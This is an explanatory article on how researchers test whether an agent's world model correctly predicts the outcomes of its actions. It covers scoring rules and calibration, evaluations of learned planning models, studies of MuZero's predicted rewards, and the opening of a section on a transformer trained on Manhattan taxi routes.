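# How to test whether an agent correctly predicts the outcomes of its actions

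## What an agent's world model is and how its predictions are scored

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and observes the result. The simplest agents map each observation straight to an action. Others plan by working out where each available action would lead and comparing the results before choosing one. Planning needs a *world model*, which is whatever in the agent predicts how its environment will change, given the current state and an action. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world and use them to try out actions before taking them. Around 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined acting, model-learning and planning in one loop. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the current use of the term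 back to both.

Researchers test an agent's predictions as well as its success at tasks, because task results alone don't show whether its world model is accurate. A planning agent may fail because of a fault in its world model, its sensors, its search through possible plans or the goal its designers gave it. It can also reach a goal by habit or luck even if it predicted every step wrongly.

### A robot in front of a door

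Suppose a robot has to cross a building and open doors on the way. The building's *state* at any moment includes where the robot stands and which doors are open or locked. When the robot takes an *action*, such as pushing a door, the state can change. The *transition function* is the true rule behind these changes. It gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, and textbooks usually write it P(s′ | s, a). In a robotics exercise from the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, pushing a closed door opens it with probability 0.8, pushing an open door leaves it open, and doing nothing leaves the door as it is.

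The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, such as "push until the door opens". A *reward* is a number that the designers attach to a result, such as 1 when the door opens and 0 otherwise. The *value* of a state is the sum of future rewards expected from it, with later rewards usually counting for less. Suppose each push has a 0.8 chance of opening the door, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9. Under the push-until-open policy, the value V of being in front of the closed door satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.98. A robot whose world model put the chance of a successful push at 0.5 would get 0.91 from the same calculation. If a detour through another room were worth 0.95, this robot would wrongly take the detour because it underestimates the value of pushing.

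In a building with forty doors, the robot has to chain its predictions. It predicts the result of the first push, uses that predicted result as the starting point for the next prediction, and continues to the end of the corridor. A sequence of steps predicted this way is called a *rollout*.

The Chicago exercise also has a different kind of probability, which describes the robot's camera. The camera reports "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed. If the robot starts from even odds and does nothing, one reading of "open" raises its probability that the door is open from 0.5 to 0.75, which is an estimate of the door's current state. If the robot then pushes the door, it should expect, before looking again, that the door is open with probability 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. This is a prediction of the action's outcome. Another reading of "open" raises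 the probability to about 0.98, which is again an estimate of the current state.

An agent's estimate of the current state and its prediction of what an action will do can be wrong independently. A robot with a dirty camera may mistake a closed door for an open one and still know exactly what a push does. Another robot may see perfectly but expect to push open a door that opens towards it. Both are cases of *misrepresentation*, an internal state that represents the world as being, or becoming, other than it is. A test of predicted outcomes is meant to detect only the second kind of error, so it scores the prediction from the true starting state. If the door in the example was in fact closed, the right forecast was 0.8. The robot's forecast was 0.15 too high entirely because it estimated that the door was probably already open, not because it was wrong about what a push does.

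A trained network can also encode the current state accurately and still predict the next one badly. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt a small world model for a toy environment in which a dot moves between two rooms through a door. In one version, a data-handling mistake gave the network only one in five of the dot's actions. A simple linear readout could recover the dot's position almost perfectly from both this version and the corrected one (R² above 0.997 for both). But the faulty version's prediction error on new clips was 36 times as large, because without the missing actions it could not work out where the dot would go.

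Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of world models that work in text. They distinguish such a model from ordinary language-model output by its counterfactual task: given a state and a candidate action, it predicts how things would change if the agent took that action. By this standard, a video generator that continues footage of a corridor, however realistically, makes the relevant kind of prediction only if it takes an action as input, because what happens next in the corridor depends on whether the agent pushes something.

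### Finding the prediction, and finding the right answer

To score a prediction, a tester first has to find it. This is easiest when the agent states its prediction in words or as a numerical output, such as "the door will open, 80%". If it doesn't, the tester can look for the prediction in the agent's internals. A network's internal encoding of a situation, its *latent state*, may not resemble anything observable, so researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads one chosen fact from the network's internal activity, such as whether the door will be open after a push. Because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, researchers also make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the internal activity, and check whether behaviour changes as expected. As a last resort, the tester can infer predictions from the agent's choices, but a choice may have other explanations.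 For example, a robot that walks past an unlocked door and takes a long corridor acts as if pushing the door would fail, but it might have another reason to stay out of that room.

The right answer can likewise come from three sources. If the tester has a simulator that contains the true transition function, the tester can try any action in any state and read off the result. AMLGym's *Predictive power metrics*, a notebook for a software library that tests learned planning models, does this by building one simulator from the learned model and one from a reference model, then comparing them over a set of test states. If no such simulator exists, the tester may have recorded transitions, which are logs of a state, an action and the state that followed. These take little effort to use, but they cover only what was done by the *behaviour policy*, the policy that produced the data from which the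 world model was learned, so a log from a robot that always pushed has no data on pulling.

Outcomes can also come from live execution, in a *closed-loop test* where the agent acts on its predictions and the real environment responds to each action. This is the most authoritative source of outcomes, but it also has the most practical problems. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out that hardware wears out, starting conditions vary between trials, and repeating a physical experiment is expensive. It also warns that simulators run simplified physics, and that a world model can pass a simulated test using shortcuts that fail in a real room.

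### Rules about when an action is possible

Some predictions are yes-or-no, such as whether a door will open if pushed. Suppose the robot's model marks 60 doors as openable, including 45 of the 50 that really are. *Precision* is the share of the predicted doors that are truly openable, 45/60 = 0.75. *Recall* is the share of the truly openable doors that the model predicted, 45/50 = 0.90. The 15 doors wrongly marked as openable lower precision, and the robot will push each of them without success. The 5 openable doors that the model missed lower recall. The robot will take detours to avoid them and may never find out that the detours were unnecessary.

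Research on automated planning has developed these measures the most. In classical planning, every action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and *effects*, the facts that it changes. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. Several algorithms learn the preconditions and effects from recordings of an agent acting. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, a November 2025 workshop paper by Stern, Lamanna and colleagues, compares three ways to test whether an algorithm has learned them correctly.

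The oldest approach, syntactic similarity, counts the conditions that the learned rules share with a reference model written by an expert. For example, suppose an action unloads a package from a truck. The reference rule requires that the truck is at the location and the package is in the truck, while the learned rule requires that the truck and the package are both at the location. One of the two learned conditions matches the reference, so precision for the preconditions is 0.5. One of the two reference conditions appears in the learned rule, so recall is also 0.5. The second approach, predictive power, ignores how the rules are written. It compares the test states in which the model permits the action with those in which the environment does, as in the door example. Where both permit it, two more scores compare the predicted changes with the real ones. The third approach, problem-solving,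 gives the learned model to a planner, runs the resulting plans in the true environment, and counts the problems solved and the false plans, which are valid in the model but fail in the environment.

Stern and colleagues ran four learning algorithms on 20 domains from the International Planning Competition. Each algorithm learned from 10 recorded trajectories per domain, in which the recorded agent mostly followed a sensible plan and took a random action 20% of the time. The states in 100 further trajectories of the same kind served as the test set. Some of their results for two of the algorithms, SAM and OffLAM, show how far the three measures can come apart:

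| Domain and algorithm | Syntactic precision of preconditions | Precision, when an action is possible | Recall, when an action is possible | Problems solved | False plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldminer, SAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 100% | 0% |
| Goldminer, OffLAM | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| Childsnack, SAM | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 100% | 0% |
| Childsnack, OffLAM | 0.97 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
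| Nomystery, SAM | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0% | 0% |

SAM's rules for Goldminer have low syntactic similarity to the reference model but solve every problem. SAM adds conditions that the reference lacks, but these nearly always hold anyway when the action is possible. For example, a rule might require a door to be both closed and not open before a push. The second condition lowers the syntactic score without changing when the action can be used. OffLAM's rules for Childsnack are nearly identical to the reference, but no plan built on them works, because they lack one precondition that mentions a specific named object, which OffLAM cannot express. Syntactic similarity weights every line of a rule equally, even though some lines affect whether plans work much more than others.

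*Representation Learning for Classical Planning from Partially Observed Traces* (2019) reports that an older algorithm, ARMS, learned from delivery records that loading a truck at a location turns that location into an airport. As a result, the planner produced plans in which the aeroplane flew to the city centre, and it solved none of the test problems.

The Goldminer row for OffLAM shows that high predictive power doesn't guarantee working plans. The model scores perfectly on predicting when actions are possible and what effects they have, yet every plan fails. The model omits that an action makes a certain fact false, an effect that never appeared in the training recordings. Since the test states came from the same sort of recordings, the gap probably hardly showed up there either. But the planner could reach states that the recorded agent had never visited. Stern and colleagues explain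 more generally that a planner using a learned model will visit different states from those in the test set, and may systematically head for states the model gets wrong if the error makes the goal look easier to reach.

The Nomystery row has the opposite fault. SAM permits an action only when the recordings prove that it is possible, so its plans never fail in execution, but in this domain it forbids so many actions that the planner finds no plans. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) shows that a model of this cautious type has perfect precision but lower recall, because it accepts few transitions, all of them correct. Scores can't determine whether this caution is worthwhile, because that depends on how much harm a mistaken shove would do.

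### Probabilities

Many real doors open on most pushes but not all, so the right prediction is a probability. A single push can't show that a forecast of 0.8 is wrong, because the door should stay shut one time in five even if the forecast is right. Testing the forecast takes repeated pushes. Even 100 pushes only just distinguish a door that opens 70% of the time from one that opens 80% of the time, because the observed share for the 70% door has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

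The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a door that opens and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. Take the door that opens 70% of the time. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 when the door opens and 0.49 when it stays shut, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 or 0.64, and its expected score is 0.22. The gap is small, but no other forecast does better than 0.7. If p is the true probability and f the forecast, a line of algebra gives

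expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term is the door's own randomness, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for misjudging the door's probability of opening. A perfect forecaster gets 0.21 on this door and about 0.01 on a door that opens 99% of the time, so a Brier score can't be judged on its own. Two forecasters' scores are comparable only if both predicted the same doors.

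A *proper scoring rule* is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probabilities it actually believes. The Brier score is proper, but it would not be if it used the plain distance between forecast and result instead of the squared distance. For a door that opens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 would then have an expected score of 0.42, while a forecast of 1.0 would have 0.30. Lower scores are better, so an agent trained on plain distance would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

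Another proper rule is the *log score*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same door, using natural logarithms, the expected log score is about 0.611 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.639 for a forecast of 0.8, so it ranks the two forecasts in the same order as the Brier score. If an agent gives an outcome zero probability and it happens, the penalty is 1 under the Brier score and infinite under the log score. Which is fairer depends on the use. The log score may be fairer for a robot that would rely on a plan because it predicted that an outcome was impossible.

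*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the robot is calibrated, the door should open on about 80% of the pushes to which it gave 0.8. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* counts calibration among the measures that matter for robots and self-driving cars, where an agent has to know when its predictions are unreliable. But a perfectly calibrated agent may still be unable to tell one door from another. Suppose half the doors in a building always open and the other half open 40% of the time. An agent that forecasts 0.7 for every door is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of all pushes succeed, and its average Brier score is 0.21. An agent that forecasts 1.0 for the reliable doors and 0.4 for the others is equally well calibrated, but it distinguishes the two kinds of door and gets a better score of 0.12.

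### From one step to fifty

A prediction of a quantity, such as the angle of a door, can be scored by how far off it is. The *one-step error* is the difference between the predicted and the actual result of a single action. If the robot predicts that a push will swing the door to 40 degrees and it swings to 43, the error is 3 degrees. When the state has many components, the error is usually measured as the length of the difference between the predicted and actual state vectors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, writes this as ε = ‖ŝ − s‖, where ŝ is the predicted next state and s is the actual one.

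A model's prediction error needs to be compared with a baseline. A building hardly changes over a tenth of a second, so a model that always predicts no change would have a tiny error. Singh therefore divides the model's error by the error of assuming that nothing moves, so only a result below 1 means the model has learned something. Text poses the same problem. Li and colleagues observe that a click on a web page usually alters a handful of elements in a page thousands of words long. A score over the whole next page would mostly measure copying, so some researchers train and score their models on the change alone.

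Errors accumulate over a rollout. If each predicted step is correct with probability 0.98 and errors are independent, the chance that a 10-step rollout contains no error is 0.98¹⁰, about 82%. For 50 steps, it is 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%.

Independence is a convenience, however, and real rollouts break it. After one mistake the next prediction starts from a state that is already false, perhaps of a kind that never occurred in training, and a further mistake becomes more likely. A standard bound makes the point for continuous quantities. Let ε be the largest one-step error, and let L be the factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two nearby states in a single step. If the rollout is off by e at some step, then at the next it is off by at most L × e, the old error stretched, plus a fresh ε. Adding this up over H steps gives a total error of at most

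ε × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1).

With a one-step error of 1 millimetre, the error after 50 steps can reach about 1.16 metres if L = 1.1 but stays under a centimetre if L = 0.9. How much harm a small one-step error does therefore depends on whether the system magnifies small differences or damps them.

In practice, prediction error can either grow or shrink over a rollout. *SmallWorlds* (2025), which tested several world models in small isolated environments, found that one model, MoSim, had relatively low short-term error, but its error grew exponentially as rollouts got longer. On a task with a spinning object, errors went down later in the rollout, probably because the object comes to rest and is then easy to predict. Similarly, a robot that misjudged the speed of a swinging door would have a smaller prediction error once the door had stopped against the wall.

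For these reasons, researchers also measure long rollouts directly. *Live in the Moment* (2022) defines the h-step error as the distance between the states that the model's rollout and the real rollout reach at step h. Li and colleagues describe another measure, the consistency ratio, which is the share of trajectories successful in the world model that also succeed in the real environment. *From Word to World* (2025) reports ratios of 96%, 91% and 92% for a fine-tuned language model in three structured text environments, with drift in more open-ended ones. In the terms of the door example, this ratio is a precision, so it doesn't count workable trajectories that the model wrongly ruled out.

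Singh's results suggest that the model with the lowest one-step error is not necessarily the best one to plan with. Three trained models had one-step errors of 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116 relative to the nothing-moves baseline. For goals a short way off, success rose as the error fell, from 78% to 84% to 94%. For goals four times as far ahead in the recordings, the least accurate model did best, with success rates of 54%, 12% and 20% in the same order. The two more accurate models overshot and on average finished farther from the goal than a dot that moved at random. These results don't establish that greater accuracy makes planning worse, because they come from one toy environment, with 50 episodes per figure and a single training run per model, and the least accurate model also took a different number of past frames as input.

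Part of the explanation is that planning searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome, which favours errors that make a plan look good. The textbook's term for this is *model exploitation*. Suppose the robot's model is right about 39 of 40 doors but wrongly treats the other, a locked steel door, as open. A robot that wandered at random would seldom encounter the error, but a planning robot will choose the steel door whenever it appears to be on the shortest route. The robot will fail to arrive on all of those trips, even though its model scores 97.5% on the list of doors.

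Unless testers have a simulator they can rewind, they see only the outcome of the action the agent chose. If a robot pushes an object, for example, it doesn't find out what pulling would have done. An agent's predictions about actions it rarely takes can therefore stay wrong even when all these scores look good.

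## MuZero: comparing a game-playing agent's predicted rewards with the real game

A computer game is a simulator that testers can rewind, which makes it easy to test an agent's predictions about actions it rarely takes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games without access to their rules. MuZero's world model predicts rewards and values, but not what the board or screen will look like, so the test compared the model's predicted rewards with the ones the real game gave.

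### How MuZero plans a move

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with a perfect simulator of chess, shogi or Go. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with a neural network that learns from play. The network has three parts:

- The *representation function* encodes recent observations, such as the last eight positions of a Go board or the last 32 frames of an Atari video game, into a latent state.
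- The *dynamics function* takes a latent state and a candidate action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next latent state.
- The *prediction function* takes a latent state and outputs its estimated value and a probability for each possible move. These probabilities are the *policy prior*, the network's first guess at a good move before any search.

Because the dynamics function can run on its own output, MuZero can roll out a line of play of any length without observing the real game again. A game with four possible actions has over a million sequences of ten moves, too many to try them all, so MuZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows a tree of possible futures one position at a time. Each round, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a move that isn't yet in the tree. The dynamics function predicts the reward and latent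 state for that move, and the prediction function estimates the new state's value. The search adds this value to the predicted rewards along the path, with the usual discount, and uses the total to update the average it keeps for each move on the path.

After 50 simulations in an Atari game, or 800 in a board game, MuZero chooses a real move at random, favouring the moves that the simulations tried most often. It then encodes the new observation from the game and starts a new search, so errors in one rollout don't carry over to the next real move.

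At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest score on a formula that is approximately

Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average value found for the move so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P is the move's probability under the policy prior. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from the position. Suppose move A has a Q of 0.5 after 12 tries and move B has a Q of 0.6 after 4 tries. If the prior gives A 90% and B 10%, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.70, so the search follows A even though B has the higher Q. If the prior gives each move 50%, A scores 0.69 and B scores 1.10, so the search follows B.

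### What the latent state has to contain

To train the network, Schrittwieser and colleagues took stretches of recorded play, encoded the first position and ran the dynamics function forward for five steps, using the actions MuZero had taken. They adjusted the network to bring its reward, value and policy prior at each step closer to their targets. The target for the reward was the reward the game gave. The target for the value was the final result in board games. In Atari games, it was the rewards MuZero collected over the next several steps, plus the search's estimate of what would follow. The target for the policy prior was the share of the search's simulations that went to each move, so the prior gradually learned to imitate the search.

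No part of this training compares the latent state with the board or the screen. Earlier learned models predicted whole images or kept enough information to reconstruct them. Schrittwieser's group argues that this uses most of a model's capacity on detail that may not matter for play. Those models also did worse at Atari games than programs that learn without a world model. MuZero beat R2D2, the best of those programs, in 42 of 57 Atari games and matched AlphaZero's superhuman play at Go, chess and shogi.

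As a result, some of MuZero's latent states look wrong but do no harm. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with a *decoder*, an extra network that turns latent states back into pictures of the game. In one search tree for Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, the search continued past a win for Black to an impossible position where White also had five in a row. The decoded board was blurry, but the predicted value still reflected Black's win. Across 500 games, predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. A test of whether latent states depict legal positions would have counted these states as failures.

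### When a model is good enough for planning

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, give an exact standard for models of this kind. A model is *proper value equivalent* to its environment for a set of policies Π if

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every policy π in Π and every state s,

where v_π(s) is the true value of state s under policy π and ṽ_π(s) is its value according to the model. Imagine a video game with clouds drifting behind the action. A model that predicts motionless clouds gets nearly every next frame wrong, but it can still meet this standard because the clouds never affect the score.

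The original definition of *value equivalence* was stricter. It uses functions that assign a number to each state, and the model must correctly predict the expected sum of the next action's reward and the discounted number assigned to the following state. If this must hold for every policy and every such function, only a model that predicts everything correctly, including the clouds, qualifies. The newer definition requires only that the model get the policies' values right, so many different models can satisfy it.

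The standard's usefulness depends on which policies are in Π. Suppose Π contains every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy according to the model is then also the best in the environment. Leaving out a single policy can break this guarantee. If the only optimal policy is missing, the model may assign it too low a value, and the planner will then choose a worse one.

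They also show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss puts an upper limit on its error by this standard, so reducing the loss should bring the model closer to value equivalence. But MuZero trains only on games it played using its past policies, which are a tiny fraction of all possible policies.

### From one-step errors to value errors

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how wrong a model's values can be if its one-step predictions are nearly right. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, write it as

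|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

V is the true value of a state under some policy, V̂ is its value according to the model, and γ is the discount applied to each step of delay. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of a single step. ε_T is the largest L1 transition error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of all possible next states. For example, if a push opens a door with probability 0.8 and the model predicts 0.795, the L1 error is 0.005 for "open" plus 0.005 for "closed", or 0.01.

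The lemma assumes that the model and the environment have the same states and actions, that the same policy acts in both, and that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The error limits must hold in every state, not just on average.

With a discount of 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Suppose the model predicts rewards perfectly and has an L1 transition error of 0.01. At each step, it assigns at most 0.005 of the probability to the wrong states. Being in the wrong state can change the value by at most 100, so one step's error adds at most 0.99 × 0.005 × 100 = 0.495 to the value error. Summing the discounted errors over all future steps multiplies this by 100, which gives 49.5. The lemma therefore allows a value error of almost half the range of possible values, even when none of the model's probabilities is off by more than half a percentage point.

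This bound is loose because it counts a new error of 0.005 at every step, even for probability that has already gone to the wrong states. Over enough steps, the misplaced probability adds up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much probability is still on the right states, and their bound for the same numbers is about 33.1. No smaller bound is possible, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a 0.5% chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. The true value is 100 and the model's value is about 66.9.

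Real models may do much better than this worst case, since their errors can cancel out or concern irrelevant details like the clouds, but the lemma can't show whether they do. It also doesn't apply directly to MuZero, whose latent states aren't the states of the game, so there are no matching probabilities to compare.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a second version of the lemma that uses the model's average error on its training data instead of its largest error anywhere. This version adds a term that grows as the policy being evaluated differs more from the behaviour policy. With a discount of 0.99, this term alone exceeds the whole value scale unless the two policies are almost identical, so the bound is of little use as a numerical limit on the error. But it suggests looking for errors in predictions about policies unlike the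 one that produced the data.

An agent can also limit accumulated error by predicting a plan's final result without simulating the steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares the two approaches for plans whose final reward lies between 0 and 1. If an agent simulates H steps and then evaluates the result, its error is at most H times the one-step error, plus the error of the evaluation. If it predicts the result directly, with an error of at most ε, it chooses a plan that is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, however long the plans are. This helps only if ε is small, and distant results may be hard to predict directly. MuZero combines the two approaches by predicting values directly, but from latent states that it computes one step at a time.

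### Replaying predictions in the real game

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced, and 30 on Lunar Lander, where it fires engines to land a spacecraft. They trained another 20 on the Atari game Breakout, where it moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Each agent had different random starting settings, and the researchers saved copies of it at several stages of training. They chose games with deterministic rules, including a special version of Lunar Lander, so they could find the true outcome of any sequence of actions by replaying it once.

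Their measure, the *value prediction error*, starts from a real state and a sequence of h actions. The real game gives rewards r₀, r₁ and so on, while MuZero's rollout for the same actions predicts u₀, u₁ and so on. The error is

|Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ uₖ|, with k running from 0 to h − 1.

Suppose an agent takes four actions in Breakout and the third breaks a brick, for a reward of 1, and the discount is 0.99. If the model predicts no reward, its error is 0.98. If it predicts the reward one action late, its error is about 0.01. The measure penalises a missing reward far more than a slightly mistimed one, which is reasonable for a model meant to estimate values.

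To measure the error for a whole policy, the researchers averaged the real and predicted total rewards over the action sequences the policy would produce, then took the difference. Overestimates for some sequences can therefore cancel underestimates for others. The measure also leaves out MuZero's estimate of what happens after the last step, so it tests only the predicted rewards.

The first experiment tested each model on its own behaviour policy, which should be the easiest case because that policy supplied the training data. The errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models were trained on rollouts of these same lengths, so the errors didn't grow just because the rollouts were longer than those in training. The models were not value equivalent, as Grimm's group defined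 it, even for the policy that had produced their data.

The second experiment covered actions that the agents would seldom choose. From each sampled state, He and colleagues tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two games. They ranked the sequences by their probability under the behaviour policy. In all three games, the errors tended to be larger for less likely sequences. The pattern became clearer with more training, possibly because the trained agents had settled on fewer choices and so produced less varied data.

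No sensible player would choose some of those sequences, so errors on them might not matter. The third experiment therefore used the model from one stage of an agent's training to evaluate the agent's policy at other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, which were generally better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

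The model's errors about later policies limit how far planning can improve an agent. If the model undervalues a much better way of playing, searching more deeply in that model won't find it. MuZero still improves over training, probably because each search only has to find a slightly better policy close to the current one. MuZero can then play with that policy and retrain the model on the new games.

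### Searching without the policy prior

He and colleagues next tested how well the models supported planning. They ran the search with MuZero's learned model and with the game's true rules, each with and without the policy prior. To remove the prior, they gave every move the same probability. They also replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random play inside the model, because good value estimates could have hidden a bad model.

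Without the prior, searching in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far worse than searching with the true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, searching in the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, given enough simulations, but the gain was small compared with the gain from searching with the true rules. In Breakout, more simulations helped, but the search never did better than the prior alone.

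The prior helps partly by directing the search to good moves, which saves time with any model, even a perfect one. But in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior hurt performance more with the learned model than with the true rules, and extra simulations didn't quickly make up for it. This suggests that the prior also reduces the effect of the model's errors on the search. It imitates the behaviour policy, whose usual moves are the ones the model has seen most often and predicts best. In Cart Pole agents at an early stage of training, searches with the prior stayed closer to the prior's most probable moves and had smaller value prediction errors than searches without it. However, the prior also steers the search away from unfamiliar moves that might be better.

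These search tests were more demanding than normal play. They allowed planning up to 128 steps ahead in Lunar Lander, although the model had trained on ten-step rollouts. MuZero normally avoids such long rollouts by using its learned value estimates. The complete program played much better with search than without it throughout training, though He and colleagues note that the value estimates may account for part of the improvement.

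### Why better predictions may not give better play

Suppose an agent has two plans, worth 10 and 9. One model's estimates are 9.4 and 9.6, off by 0.6 on each. Another model's estimates are 14 and 13, off by 4 on each. The first model is much more accurate, but an agent that uses it will choose the worse plan. An agent that uses the second will choose the better one, because it only needs the plans in the right order. Researchers call this problem *objective mismatch*. Designers train the model to predict accurately, but the agent uses it to choose actions, and more accurate predictions don't always lead to better choices. Singh's two-room experiments may be an example, since the least accurate of his three models did best on distant goals.

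*Should Models Be Accurate?* (Saleh, 2023) took this idea further by training a model only to be useful. The model generated imaginary experience for an agent in a small maze where the rewards moved from time to time. Its training score depended on whether that experience helped the agent learn, not on whether it resembled the real maze. Under idealised conditions, with training in advance and access to data that an agent wouldn't normally have, this model beat an accurate one. Without those advantages, it matched the accurate model overall. The result comes from one simple maze, but it shows that a model could fail a test of its predictions and still help an agent learn.

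A planner can exploit its model by choosing plans that the model overrates, even if the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose ten plans are all truly worth 5, and the model values each at either 4 or 6 with equal chance. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, and the planner will then choose an overrated plan. If the model correctly valued an eleventh plan at 5.8, the planner would almost always reject it for a plan worth 5. A larger search can make this worse because it is more likely to find an overrated plan. The policy prior reduces the risk by steering the search away from plans that look good only because the model has had little training on them.

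Guei and colleagues found signs of objective mismatch in MuZero. They trained several versions on Breakout, varying the weight given to how well the decoder reconstructed the screen. Four of the versions also had an extra training term meant to keep predicted latent states close to encoded ones. Their average scores, from the lowest reconstruction weight to the highest, were 384, 382, 359 and 359. The reconstructed images were mostly wrong at the two lower weights and much better at the two higher ones. The researchers saw no clear trend in the scores, so this doesn't show that sharper predictions hurt play, but the quality of the images was a poor guide to how well these four versions played.

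### Other games and longer searches

He and colleagues studied one algorithm in three deterministic games, and they caution against applying their conclusions directly to other algorithms, especially those with additional training objectives. Guei and colleagues tested MuZero on more games: 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their agents differed slightly from the original MuZero because they had the added decoder, which affects what the latent states contain but made little overall difference to how well the agents played.

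Errors again generally grew with rollout length, but less in the board games than in the Atari games. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded positions roughly followed the real game even when the model predicted the whole game from its first position. In the Atari games, they did so for five-step rollouts, the length used in training, but not when rollouts were much longer.

The researchers also found a reason why MuZero plays well despite these errors. Its search scores a move by averaging the values of many predicted positions. In Go, some of those values were too high and others too low, so averaging over 15 or 30 steps of a rollout gave a much smaller error than using a single prediction. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, apparently because the errors were mostly in the same direction. Averaging therefore does little to correct the errors of a model that consistently overrates a line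 of play.

The effect of longer searches also depended on the game. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already achieved the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors built up over the longer rollouts. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a milder difference between Go and Atari games. In Go, MuZero's learned model performed as well as a perfect one even with about 100 times as much search as in training. Across the Atari games, the benefit of extra search levelled off at around 100 simulations.

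Guei's group concludes that planning corrects the model's errors, while He's group concludes that those errors limit planning. Both can be true because Guei's agents kept the prior and the learned value estimates that He's search tests removed. With both, a moderate-sized search mostly stays among familiar positions, where the model's errors are small enough to average out.

Neither study tested agents such as Dreamer, which learn a world model by reconstructing their observations and then learn to act from the model's rollouts. He and colleagues suggest that reconstruction might help a model generalise from little data, because each observation contains much more to learn from than a single reward.

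## Manhattan taxi routes: valid next turns from an incoherent map

MuZero outputs its predicted rewards as numbers, so testers can compare them directly with the real game. A network that gives driving directions outputs only the next turn, not the intersection it leads to. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested such a network's implicit map by checking which sequences of turns the network treats as possible.

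The researchers represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each street leaves an intersection in one of eight compass directions, and no two streets leave the same intersection in the same direction. A training example lists an origin, a destination, the turns between them (such as north, north-west, east) and an end-of-route marker. The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, from scratch to predict the next item in these lists.

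Vafa and colleagues built three training sets. The first has 2.9 million shortest paths between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014. The second has 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after adding random delays to the streets to imitate traffic. The third has 91 million random walks, made by picking each turn at random from the available streets.

### Telling two states apart

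A *deterministic finite automaton* is a system with a finite number of states and a rule that gives exactly one next state for each state and input. The taxi task fits this description, with the taxi's current intersection and destination as the state and a turn as the input. A turn where no street exists leads to a "reject" state that no later turn can leave.

One test is to check whether the network's next turn is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that permits exactly the legal next moves in every state has recovered the whole automaton. But they also use a game called cumulative Connect-4 to show that a network can get nearly every state right and still have learned almost nothing.

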